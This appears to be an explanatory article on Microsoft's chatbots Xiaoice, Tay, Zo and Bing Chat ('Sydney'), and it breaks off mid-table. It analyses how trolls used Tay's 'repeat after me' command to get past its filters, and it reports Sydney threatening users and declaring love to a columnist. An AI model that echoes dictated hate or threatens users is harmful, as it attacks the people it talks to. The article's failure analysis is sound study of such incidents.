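# Microsoft's social chatbots from Xiaoice and Tay to Zo and Bing's Sydney: were the lessons of Tay learned?

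## Tay, Xiaoice, Zo and Bing Chat: the background

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after users had got it to post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. Writers usually compare it with three other Microsoft chatbots. Xiaoice, the Chinese chatbot on which Microsoft modelled Tay, appeared in 2014. Zo replaced Tay in the United States in December 2016. Bing Chat, which Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, used a much more powerful kind of model, and in some conversations it called itself Sydney, a code name from its development.

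After Microsoft withdrew Tay, Peter Lee, the head of its research arm, apologised and promised that the company would learn from the experience. People still disagree about whether it did, partly because Microsoft never published Tay's design, so nobody outside the company can be sure what there was to learn.

| | Launch | Country | Platforms | Intended users | Technology | End or present status |
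|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoice | 2014 | China, later Japan and elsewhere | Weibo, WeChat and in time more than 40 others | General public, many of them young | Retrieved and generated replies | Chinese platforms removed it at least three times; a separate company since July 2020; its main app has since closed |
| Tay | 23 March 2016 | United States | Twitter, Kik, GroupMe | 18- to 24-year-olds | Unpublished; public data, staff-written material, learning from users | Withdrawn after about 16 hours; back by accident on 30 March 2016 |
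| Zo | December 2016 | United States | Kik first, then Messenger, Skype, Twitter, GroupMe | Teenagers | Neural networks plus hand-written rules | Shut down in stages, March to September 2019 |
| Bing Chat ("Sydney") | February 2023 | International | Bing search | People searching the web | Large language model with a system prompt | Renamed Copilot in late 2023 |

### Basic terms

Xiaoice, Tay and Zo were social chatbots, programs built mainly for companionable conversation rather than for completing tasks. Microsoft intended Bing Chat to answer the questions people bring to a search engine, so any comparison with Tay is a little lopsided. All four had a persona, the character a chatbot presents through its name, age, tone, opinions and manner. Tay's persona was a flippant 19-year-old American woman, described in its Twitter tagline as having "zero chill".

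Retrieved replies come from a store of existing sentences. Staff can in principle read through the store and remove anything they dislike. Generated replies are composed word by word by a trained model, so they may be sentences that nobody has written or checked before. Most social chatbots also keep editorial responses, which staff write in advance for when the system has no acceptable reply or the user's message is improper.

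Here, "learning from users" means only using what users say to change what the chatbot later says to *other people*. Many chatbots remember things about the person they are talking to, and Microsoft announced that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to individuals. Learning from users can carry one person's abuse into a stranger's conversation, which tailoring alone does not do.

Bing Chat used a large language model and a system prompt, both of which came after Tay. A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and can then hold a conversation. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions, placed before the conversation, that tell the model how to behave.

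### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and its Bing unit built Tay. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that the company disclosed little on launch day about how Tay worked. Its developers had used anonymised public data and material from a writing staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay imitated the way 18- to 24-year-olds talk online, and by the afternoon of its launch it was joking about marijuana. Microsoft advertised Tay as improving with use. Before the release, the Microsoft researcher Kati London told a reporter, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

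The idea for Tay came from Xiaoice, Microsoft's chatbot in China. Xiaoice had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo, 15 million of whom chatted with it, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Young Chinese confided in it when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, according to a New York Times account quoted by Santa Clara University. Lee wrote afterwards that this success had made his team wonder whether such a chatbot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment", and Tay was the experiment to find out.

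Lee said the team had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run user studies and stress-tested it under a variety of conditions. Some of the filtering was visible in Tay's safe, prepared answers to questions about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. Sources at Microsoft also told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity. But Lee described the purpose of the stress tests as making conversation with Tay "a positive experience", which sounds more like checking whether well-meaning people would enjoy it than trying to make Tay misbehave. He also said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, though he did not say which.

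Anyone on Twitter could write to Tay and read, copy or share its replies, so any slip was public. On a messaging service such as Kik, an ugly reply would mostly have stayed in the chat that produced it. Tay gained more than 50,000 followers almost at once and sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Over 16 hours, that is about a hundred tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out.

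Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, published the fullest outside reconstruction of the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space, in 2016. The first thread he found about Tay appeared at 11:00 on 23 March on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose regulars enjoy provoking people. For nearly six hours these users threw abuse at the chatbot more or less at random. This amused them, but Thomas saw no sign that they knew how Tay worked or that they were changing it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with a demonstration.

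Microsoft later called this a "coordinated attack". That description fits the late afternoon better than the morning, and even then the coordination consisted of instructions that anyone could follow. Word reached 8chan, a similar board, and people with no connection to either board joined in once they saw what was possible.

Just after midnight Tay posted that it needed sleep after so many conversations, then stopped posting. Microsoft spent the morning of 24 March deleting the worst tweets. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that one of them called for genocide, using slurs for Black and Jewish people.

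Lee apologised on 25 March in a post on Microsoft's official blog, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, which represented neither Microsoft nor the way it had designed Tay. He said that a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability, and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Tay would return only when the company was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent". Lee said Microsoft would do everything possible to limit technical exploits, but could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes.

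Five days later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on while working on the program (Snopes, 2016). On 30 March the account posted a few tweets about smoking marijuana, then got stuck in a loop, tweeting several times a second that the reader was too fast and should take a rest. Each tweet mentioned Tay's own username, so the tweets appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay offline again, made the account private and said it had released Tay by accident during testing. It never made Tay public again.

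### Repeated on command, or absorbed?

Two explanations of Tay's posts were circulating within a day. One was that Tay repeated text because users told it to. The other was that Tay learned what users said and later reused it without being told to. Walker (2016), writing in the magazine Reason on 24 March, distinguished the two, treating "repeat after me" as badly conceived programming and the learning as a further problem. Many later accounts conflate them.

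There is good evidence that Tay produced much of its worst material by repeating users on command. BuzzFeed News followed one exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then typed "repeat after me" with the remark attached, and Tay posted it. So some filter did catch the subject in ordinary conversation, but the command bypassed it. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which drew on a search through Tay's tweets, also attributed many of the nastiest to copying.

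Trolls also exploited a second feature, a harmless game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Users sent it pictures of Hitler, which its makers had not thought of. This did not require Tay to learn anything either.

Tay wrote some of its offensive posts without being told to repeat them. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which Tay was asked whether the Holocaust had happened and replied "It was made up", adding a clapping emoji. Tay also produced both a compliment and a sneer about Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete who had come out as a transgender woman the year before. According to The Verge, users had not asked it to repeat either.

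Much of the coverage concluded, without sufficient evidence, that Tay had learned its offensive statements from its attackers. BuzzFeed News reported that Tay had learned racist invective and then produced it unprompted, but in the exchange it described in most detail, a user had dictated the words. *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, gives a stronger example. One user tweeted to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, though he wasn't sure. Tay soon posted the same claim without the doubt. This looks like learning, but Tay's post was a three-word slogan that other users may well have been feeding it that day, and the sequence alone can't rule out that one of them had dictated it.

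Thomas publicly changed his mind on this point within hours. His first version stated that text inserted through "repeat after me" became part of Tay's language system and could turn up again in other conversations. He then looked for cases, found none, and added a correction to Exploring Possibility Space. As far as he could see, Tay had repeated the text once, on command, and trolls had spread the screenshots. He also pointed out that a screenshot can leave out the command, which makes a dictated tweet look spontaneous.

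This is the most careful work anyone outside Microsoft did, but it has limits. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, as he admitted, and Microsoft was deleting tweets while he searched. His failure to find reuse in the remaining tweets is only moderate evidence that there was none.

The uncommanded posts may also have come from the material Tay was built from. Thomas thought the Gervais tweet looked like an ordinary product of a program that draws on a large body of text. In his view, Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and fitted them into a ready-made sentence about a comedian. He suggested that if the question had been whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have used the same pattern to say that he learned religion from Jesus. Tay could therefore have produced the tweet without a troll teaching it to. The Holocaust answer could have a similarly ordinary origin, since "it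 was made up" could answer questions about many things. Microsoft's website described the public data behind Tay as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", but some critics at the time argued that the cleaning had been poor and that Tay was toxic before any user reached it.

Tay's contradictory posts are also evidence against the popular story that Twitter converted it to Nazism, because they show that it was not forming a view. The Verge noted that within 15 hours Tay called feminism a cult and a cancer and also said that it loved feminism.

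Microsoft staff do seem to have written one set of Tay's replies. Tay at first answered a question about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game world, with a vague "i think i do". Later it sent several users near-identical messages saying that Gamergate was bad and that all genders deserved fair treatment. The Washington Post took this as a sign that Tay's staff had begun to step in, while Thomas took it for a rule against trolling. On either reading the replies were editorial, so Microsoft could evidently set a fixed answer for a chosen topic. This makes it odder that the repeat command had no such guard.

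The command's origin is also unsettled. Thomas argued that it was too blunt and mechanical for a conversational system to have learned, and guessed that developers had left it in from an early stage. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, which had drawn attention to the command early on, backed his more specific theory that Tay used rules from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot whose scripts include a "repeat after me" instruction, and that nobody had removed it. Microsoft has not confirmed this. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* still described it as unclear whether the function was built in or learned. A commenter on Thomas's blog who claimed to have worked on Tay said it was a search engine, not AI. If so, Tay largely retrieved its replies, but the comment is anonymous and therefore weak evidence.

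### What Microsoft conceded, and why the cause matters

Microsoft's own statements give some support both to the idea that Tay learned from users and to the idea that users dictated its tweets. The first statement, on 24 March, suggested learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that a spokesperson the same day blamed a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", which sounds more like the repeat command. In a post on 25 March, Lee referred both to a vulnerability that attackers exploited and to AI systems that "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". Lee did not specify what the vulnerability or the oversight was. Because the design is unpublished and the worst tweets are gone, nobody can say what share of them each cause produced. On the surviving evidence, dictation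 probably produced many of the worst tweets and Tay's source material or its learning produced the rest, with learning the least well supported of the three.

Each cause needs a different fix. If a command caused the trouble, the fix is to delete it and look harder for similar ones before release, as Thomas concluded. He regarded Tay as a failure of ordinary software quality control and thought Lee overlooked this when he described an unforeseen attack. On that view, Tay's failure offers few lessons about learning from users, and a later chatbot could still learn from them.

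If Tay absorbed abuse from users, deleting the command that made it repeat their words would not fix the fault. It would also need a barrier between what users say to it and what it says to everyone else. Thomas quoted a developer whose chatbot turned racist within a day or two of going live, and who traced the change through his logs to one vitriolic user. Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, lets its bots remember details within one conversation, but a supervisor must approve anything they retain globally, as its chief executive Lauren Kunze explained in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. Kunze said that 4chan users had organised several attempts to corrupt Mitsuku, the company's prize-winning chatbot, and had failed. She was speaking for a competitor, but the safeguard is simple and addresses the problem of absorbed abuse. It would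 not have stopped users from making Tay post their words immediately with the repeat command.

Removing the repeat command and stopping the chatbot from learning from users would not be enough if the offensive associations were already in the text it was built on. The chatbot could still draw on that text to produce a vile sentence in answer to a civil question. Preventing that means cleaning the data or checking replies before sending them.

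On Tay's first day, a user prompted it to insult Zoe Quinn by name. Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate, complained that designers in 2016 should be asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" while they were still building a product, The Washington Post reported. That criticism applied regardless of how Tay came to produce the insult.

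## Three views on whether Microsoft learned from Tay

People who ask whether Microsoft learned from Tay often have different lessons in mind. Some mean that a chatbot should not post whatever strangers tell it to, and others mean that a company should not rush out a product before testing it. Microsoft could have learned either without the other, so it helps to split "the lesson of Tay" into narrower claims and check each against what the company did next.

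### Six possible lessons

Lee's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016), is the closest thing to an official list of what the company thought it had learned. Lee clearly stated only one of the six lessons below, that a company should expect organised hostile users.

1. Do not let users dictate or reshape what the chatbot says to others. Lee wrote that staff were fixing the "specific vulnerability", but he drew no rule from it. He had expected Tay to get better through more contact with users, and he did not take that back.
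2. Expect organised hostile users. Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, and he made better anticipation of malicious intent the condition for Tay's return.
3. Do not assume that success with one audience carries over to another. Lee presented Tay as a test of exactly this, but never said what the result was. He promised only to carry forward lessons from China, Japan and the United States.
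4. Limit the first release. Lee wrote of "great caution" and of improving "step by step", which comes close. But he also called Twitter the logical place to engage with a massive group of users, and did not say that it had been too big a place to start.
5. Test a new kind of system for new kinds of failure. Lee did not mention this. He wrote about people misusing a chatbot, and had nothing to say about a chatbot that misbehaves with a well-meaning user.
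6. Act on early warnings. Lee mentioned no warnings about Tay, and this lesson owes more to the history of Bing Chat.

Lee also wrote that doing AI right means working "with many people and often in public forums", so Microsoft's public preview of Bing Chat, an unfinished chatbot, was consistent with his account. Critics who treat the preview as a broken promise are mistaken, because Lee never promised to avoid one. They have better grounds in his next sentence, where he said the company must improve "without offending people in the process", though he did not explain how it could make mistakes in public without offending anyone.

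Some people doubted that Tay offered any lessons about AI. In *What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that Tay had performed badly from the start because it was parroting its training text, and that users had not changed it. The commenter thought the only lesson was how people, and above all the media, react. The commenter also claimed that Tay had no filter for offensive material, which is hard to reconcile with its prepared answers about Eric Garner.

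### The case that Microsoft learned

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the best-known statement of this view on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, three days after Bing Chat launched. He said that Tay had not put Microsoft off building such systems but had convinced the company to "get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics", and he called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" (reported in Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, Fortune).

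According to IT Pro, Microsoft had few internal processes for governing AI before the shock of Tay in 2016. Over the next few years it set up an ethics committee and a central office for responsible AI, and wrote a company-wide standard. On this view, such committees and rules are better evidence than an apology that a company has changed, because they take money and staff time. When OpenAI, whose model Bing Chat used, offered its new technology, Microsoft's staff already had methods to apply to it. Scott said this was why the launch met less internal resistance than one might imagine.

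Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering at Microsoft and worked on Bing Chat from the beginning, gave a similar account in *Bird's eye view*, an August 2023 CTech profile. She called Tay "a very important learning experience" and said that years of earlier work had given her team tools it could reuse for each new product. CTech went further than Bird did, stating that Microsoft founded her department because of Tay and suggesting that Tay was the best thing that could have happened to the company.

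To explain why Bing Chat misbehaved, defenders of Microsoft say the company expected some mistakes and had prepared to correct them. Scott conceded on the podcast that Bing would probably make some. Bird said the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users", so her team had designed it to be easy to adjust. Each day they looked for patterns in examples people had sent in and changed the system, for instance by rewriting the system prompt. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful" among a million testers, and that a company can find only so much in a laboratory, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). Microsoft responded by capping the number of consecutive questions a tester could ask on one topic.

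All these people worked for Microsoft and had a product to defend. Scott gave his interview before the most disturbing Bing conversations became widely known. He was also not at Microsoft when Tay ran, having joined from LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought later in 2016. Fortune (2023) reported that executives at the launch event talked at length about their safeguards but gave little detail.

The new committees show that Microsoft took Tay seriously, but not that it applied any particular lesson to Bing Chat. The best evidence that it did is the waiting list, which at first kept Bing Chat from the general public, a restriction Microsoft hadn't placed on Tay. But the preview reached a million people within a month, which counts as a limited release only by Microsoft's standards.

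### The case that it did not

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of current AI, set out the opposing case as a timeline in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (Marcus, 2023). The timeline starts with Tay's withdrawal and the lessons people drew from it over the following years, which were not to release things too soon and to take care with products that can learn from the open web. In June 2022 Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard. On 2 February 2023 its president, Brad Smith, wrote about the need to build AI responsibly. Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February (Marcus gives the 6th), and within about a week reports of its bizarre behaviour were widespread.

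Marcus's last entry is a complaint that a user posted on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022 about hostile replies from a chatbot called Sydney. Marcus wrote that he at first thought the complaint was a hoax, because he could not believe that a company with Microsoft's professed principles had known about the problem and "powered through".

The argument has three premises: Tay had shown Microsoft the damage an early release could do, the company said it had rules to prevent a repeat, and evidence of trouble was on its own website more than two months before the launch. Its managers therefore either saw the complaint and ignored the warning, or missed it because they weren't watching the places where warnings would appear. Marcus did not state this conclusion and left the matter to "readers, Congress and investors". He also never wrote explicitly that Microsoft had failed to learn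 from Tay, though the entry "Lessons are learned" in that timeline is hard to read as anything but sarcasm.

Scott had told Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist to whom Sydney declared its love, that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, compared this remark with the November complaint from a user in India. If an earlier version of the chatbot had already behaved that way with a member of the public, Microsoft did not need a lab to discover it. Digital Trends summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about bizarre answers. If accurate, that report would strengthen the case.

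Alberto Romero accused Microsoft of negligence in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Bing Chat Is the Most Important Failure in AI History*, first for releasing Bing Chat before it was ready and then for "band-aiding" a serious problem that was hard to solve. He was struck that AI ethicists, safety researchers and technology journalists, who seldom agree, all thought Microsoft had done badly. His criticism does not rely on a comparison with Tay, but it supports the claim that Microsoft released Bing Chat too early. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was milder in the NPR report that GBH carried. He accepted that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors, and that nobody is sure where to draw the line. He still thought it "very clear" that Microsoft had not released Bing Chat responsibly.

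Futurism (2023) argued that Microsoft had got worse, since it withdrew Tay within 16 hours but left Bing Chat running while the chatbot threatened users. It attributed the difference to Microsoft's eagerness to enter the AI market. This is a little unfair, because Tay existed for entertainment and Microsoft lost almost nothing by removing it, whereas people were using Bing Chat to search the web. Microsoft could also limit long conversations, where much of the trouble arose, without shutting Bing Chat down.

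The critics have good support for their argument about the early release. They have less support when they cite the other half of Marcus's lesson, about products that learn from the open web, because the complaints about Sydney did not involve users teaching it what to say to other users.

### A fault fixed and a lesson missed

A third possibility is that Microsoft may have fixed only what went wrong with Tay. None of these critics defends this interpretation of the evidence outright, but it accounts for facts that neither of the other views explains well.

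Lee promised to fix one vulnerability, and some of the outside advice was just as specific. MIT Technology Review reported that the AI expert Azeem Azhar said Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust", or given a canned reply. The magazine added that Tay's makers should have stopped it from repeating comments. Following this advice would produce something like Zo, whose topic blocks deflected or ended a conversation when a listed word or subject appeared.

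Bing Chat did not repeat Tay's most obvious fault either. Roose did not dictate Sydney's declarations of love, and Sydney made them to him alone rather than on Twitter. Microsoft had apparently dealt with the dictation problem by 2023. But Mehdi told NPR that the company had not expected testers to hold hours-long conversations that became personal, much the same admission Lee had made in 2016. Both times, users behaved in ways Microsoft had not imagined when it prepared for the launch. On this reading, it had missed the wider lesson that a new chatbot will fail in unfamiliar ways and that its makers should look for those failures before many people use it.

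That lesson can easily become too broad for anyone to learn. Every product surprises its makers somehow, so if each surprise proved that Microsoft learned nothing, the same could be said of every company. A fair, narrower test is whether Microsoft tried long, personal conversations before the launch and whether it acted on the complaints it received.

This reading also assumes that Microsoft found and fixed the flaw in Tay, although outsiders still don't know for certain what the flaw was.

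### Two academic analyses of Tay

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) was written too early to judge Bing Chat, but it gives the fullest account of what there was to learn from Tay. It defines "learning software" as any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software has fixed code when it is released, and if users report an error, somebody on the team understands the code well enough to find the cause and fix it. Learning software keeps changing after release, and its developers may be unable to connect what it does with anything inside it. They therefore cannot be confident about how it will behave, and Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argue that developers should expect it to have vulnerabilities like Tay's.

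Miller and colleagues therefore argue that Microsoft can't excuse itself by saying it did not foresee this particular attack. In their view, its developers should at least have anticipated that Tay might do something unexpected, and reduced that risk before the release. They adapt the legal maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse to cover ignorance of a program's future behaviour.

They make four demands of developers whose software learns from the public:

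- control the setting in which the software first learns;
- accept laws and review boards, like those that approve university experiments on people;
- be open about what they do not know about the system;
- do more testing and filtering, and allow more time before release, than for other software.

They thought a university review board would probably have objected to Tay, whose subjects had not knowingly volunteered for an experiment. They also argued that if staff had monitored Tay properly in its first 24 hours, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets and the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. Tay tweeted so often that staff could have done this only if far fewer people had been talking to it, so in practice the proposal is another argument for a small first release.

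The paper's main weakness is that it treats Tay's misbehaviour as a result of learning, though little surviving evidence supports this. Its argument also applies only partly to Bing Chat. Bird described staff adjusting Bing Chat by hand after its launch, which is closer to ordinary software repair. The worry about opacity still applies, because developers cannot easily trace a large language model's reply to a cause either.

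Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, studied 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two main attitudes. Some users treated Tay as an innocent victim that the worst of humanity had corrupted. Others treated it as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines of science fiction. Neither view satisfied Neff and Nagy, since the first puts all the blame on users and the second imagines a technology that nobody controls. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for what happens when a person and a chatbot together produce behaviour that neither would have produced alone.

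They criticised Lee on these grounds, saying he had blamed users for Tay's behaviour as if a technology were neutral until somebody misuses it. They quoted critics who had argued that a bot which people can teach to be racist is badly designed, particularly if its makers put it on a platform known for harassment. The criticism is somewhat harsh, since Lee did accept responsibility in his post, but it fits his description of a "coordinated attack". *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) also considered who is responsible for a bot's actions, and argued that the bot can't be, because responsibility requires agency and rationality.

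Neff and Nagy's most useful observation for judging Microsoft is their comparison of Tay with Xiaoice. They wrote that functionally similar code had turned into a "racist sociopath" among American users, as Tay, while working well as Xiaoice on Chinese networks, which were less public. If a chatbot's behaviour depends this much on who is talking to it and where, years of success with one audience are weak evidence of how it will behave with another. That is a strong argument for the lesson that Lee left as a question. But without Tay's code, nobody outside Microsoft can confirm how similar the two programs were. Neff and Nagy also said that they were not trying to explain why Tay became antisocial, so their paper does not establish the cause.

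### The problem of hindsight

Both papers and nearly all the criticism appeared after Tay had failed. Once people know how something went wrong, the failure tends to look obvious, and they forget the many other things that could have gone wrong and didn't. The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a blog post from 27 March, called Tay's fate entirely predictable, but that was easier to say after the launch than before it. Microsoft had some reason for optimism beforehand, since Xiaoice had been talking to millions of people since 2014.

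Miller and colleagues anticipated the complaint, and wrote that they wanted to offer more than "we told you so". They had already argued in a 2008 paper that developers remain responsible for an artificial agent even if they do not know what it will eventually do, and in a 2011 paper that such agents should be "boringly predictable". But these warnings apply to every chatbot that learns, including any that ran for years without a scandal, so Microsoft could not have predicted from them that Tay would fail within a day.

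Joanna Bryson, who writes on AI ethics, gave a better, though brief, answer in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016). She wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better" because the state of the art was of a higher standard, but gave it credit for owning its mistake. Her argument does not rely on hindsight, because it compares Microsoft with what other developers were already doing in 2016. Pandorabots' rule that a supervisor must approve whatever its bots retain globally would support her, if such rules were already common then. Twitter was also known for harassment before Tay. It is fair to say that Microsoft should have expected hostile users, but much less fair to say that it should have expected everything they did. As New America pointed out, even a careful post-mortem can explain only part of what happened, because people have a limited ability to interpret what a machine-learning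 system has absorbed.

Microsoft can make the same defence of Bing Chat, and Scott in effect did when he said that no laboratory could have discovered Sydney's behaviour. The NPR report in GBH acknowledged that Roose's experience may have been hard to predict. But the defence is weaker in 2023 because Microsoft had already been through Tay, and because somebody had posted a complaint in November 2022, which is evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight. Hindsight may still exaggerate how visible that complaint was, since a large company's support forum receives many posts, most of them about something else.

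### What the disagreement turns on

Whether Microsoft learned from Tay depends largely on why Xiaoice lasted. If Xiaoice lasted because staff tightly controlled what it could say, then Microsoft already knew in 2016 how to run a social chatbot safely and failed to apply that knowledge to its other chatbots. If it lasted because its conversations were private, or because of Chinese users and censors, Microsoft had less knowledge to apply.

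The views also differ on Zo, which refused to discuss subjects like Hitler. People who think Tay's problem was what it said about Hitler will regard this as an improvement, while those who think the problem was that Tay could not understand what it was saying may think Zo's refusals only hide the same lack of understanding.

The view that Microsoft fixed one fault but missed the general lesson depends most on how Sydney failed. If Sydney failed in the same way as Tay, Microsoft had not fixed the fault. If Sydney failed in a new way, Microsoft may have learned everything it could from Tay and still been unprepared, unless one of the lessons was to look for new kinds of failure.

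The case against Microsoft depends most on what it knew before it released Bing Chat. If only a forum volunteer read a complaint, that would show poor monitoring. But if the complaint reached the people who chose the launch date, that would be hard to reconcile with Scott's claim that Tay had made the company serious about safety.

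## How Xiaoice chose its replies

If Xiaoice lasted because its staff controlled what it could say, the controls should be visible in its design. Outsiders know far more about that design than about Tay's. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system got from a user's message to a reply. A revised version in the journal *Computational Linguistics* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) adds a section on ethics, which deals briefly with offensive replies. That section cites a newspaper article of 6 September 2019, so the researchers were still working on it three and a half years after Tay.

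"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" describes Xiaoice as it was in mid-2018, by which time it had changed a good deal since Tay's launch. All four authors worked for Microsoft, and most of their figures come from company logs that outsiders can't check. The paper doesn't describe Tay's design, so it doesn't show which of Xiaoice's parts Tay shared.

### From message to reply

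In one of their examples, Xiaoice talks with a man who is nervous about singing in a company competition. It tells him that its idol, Ashin of the band Mayday, is a lead singer too. Some turns later the man writes, "You like Ashin that much, huh?", and Xiaoice answers, "Why not? You don't like him?"

To produce an answer like this, the program first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own. It finds the names, replaces pronouns with the names they refer to, and completes fragments. The message about Ashin already named him, but the man next wrote that he neither liked nor disliked "him", and the program changed the pronoun to "Ashin". Later it expanded his "Okay" into a request for a particular song. The program does this because it then searches for stored text, and a search for "okay" would find almost anything.

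Next, a set of classifiers (models that sort text into categories) labels the message with its topic, its intent, the user's emotion and the user's opinion of the topic. There are 11 possible intents, such as greeting or requesting, and five emotions. The team trained the classifiers on 10,000 hand-labelled conversations. The program also adds the information it has about the user, in this case a quiet, serious 25-year-old salesman whose mood had moved from sad and nervous to neutral.

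The program then draws up a similar set of labels for its reply before it looks for any words. For the Ashin message, these labels specified a happy, positive answer on the same topic, from an affectionate 18-year-old.

Xiaoice also had to decide whether to use a skill or open chat. By 2018 it had 230 skills, from weather reports to a "comforting" routine for users who seemed extremely unhappy. Keywords triggered some skills and trained models triggered others. Staff wrote the rules for most skills by hand, which made the skills' replies fairly predictable. Photographs went to a separate part of the program that wrote comments on images. Plain text messages normally went to open chat, which the team called Core Chat. It had specialised versions for subjects such as music and films.

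In open chat, the program collects possible replies from three places:

- Up to 400 come from a store of exchanges, each made up of a message and the answer to it. The team gathered these from social networks, forums, bulletin boards and news comments, and later from Xiaoice's own conversations. The program looks for stored messages that resemble the user's, in wording or in meaning, and takes the answers attached to them.
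- Up to 20 come from a neural generator, which composes replies word by word. The team trained it on the same store. It takes in both sets of labels at every word, so that the reply suits the user and stays in character. For the Ashin message, one of its candidates was "why not?"
- Up to 400 come from other texts, mainly public lectures and quotations in the news. These sentences do not answer anything, so the program finds them through related topics. Asked about Beijing, it also searches for the Great Wall at Badaling and for Beijing snacks, because people often mention these things together.

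A ranking model then scores the candidates (up to 820). The score depends on how well each one fits the message, the conversation so far and the labels for the desired reply. For the stored exchanges, it also depends on how closely the old message resembles the new one.

The team trained this model on replies that people had rated from 0 to 2. A 0 meant the reply was irrelevant or lacked empathy and would probably end the conversation. A 1 meant it was acceptable, and a 2 meant it was empathetic, in character and likely to keep the conversation going. In one example, the user has failed an exam. "Don't worry, try it next time" was rated 1, while a reply saying that at least the user no longer had to wonder about passing was rated 2.

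The scale has no separate score for harm. A cruel reply should get a 0 because it lacks empathy, but a warm and relevant reply that agreed with something vile could get a 2. The ranking model would therefore be a poor substitute for a filter on harmful replies.

The program picks its reply at random from the candidates that score above a set threshold, so the same message can get different answers on different days. If no candidate is good enough, the search takes too long, or the user's message contains something improper, it sends an editorial response. The team wanted even these responses to keep people talking. Xiaoice might say, "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" instead of admitting that it did not know. It might also suggest changing the subject.

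In a test on about 4,000 conversations, human judges gave a 0 to 35% of the program's replies when it used only stored exchanges, 67% when it used only the neural generator, and 23% when it used both. The generator was useful mainly because it could produce replies on subjects that the stored exchanges did not cover, and Xiaoice still depended heavily on existing sentences.

### Longer conversations as the goal

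The team measured success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one conversation. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) gave targets for different kinds of system. A web search should take one turn, because needing a second means the first search failed. A personal assistant should take one to three turns, and a program that completes a task such as booking travel should take three to seven. A social chatbot should reach ten or more.

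Zhou and colleagues modelled a conversation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for making a series of decisions. At each turn the program observes the state of the conversation, chooses a skill or a reply, and receives a reward that depends on how the user responds. The aim is to maximize expected CPS. In practice the framework guided the chatbot's design more than it controlled its replies. The team improved Xiaoice by trial and error, giving a new feature to some users and comparing the results, and conceded that the value of a single unified model was still unproved.

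"Expected" CPS means an average over millions of users, usually for one to six months. The long period makes the measure harder to cheat. A chatbot that keeps saying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may prolong one conversation, but few people will come back for another. Someone who uses a skill, such as asking for the weather, may stop talking sooner but may also find Xiaoice more useful and return.

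| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users | Main addition to open chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
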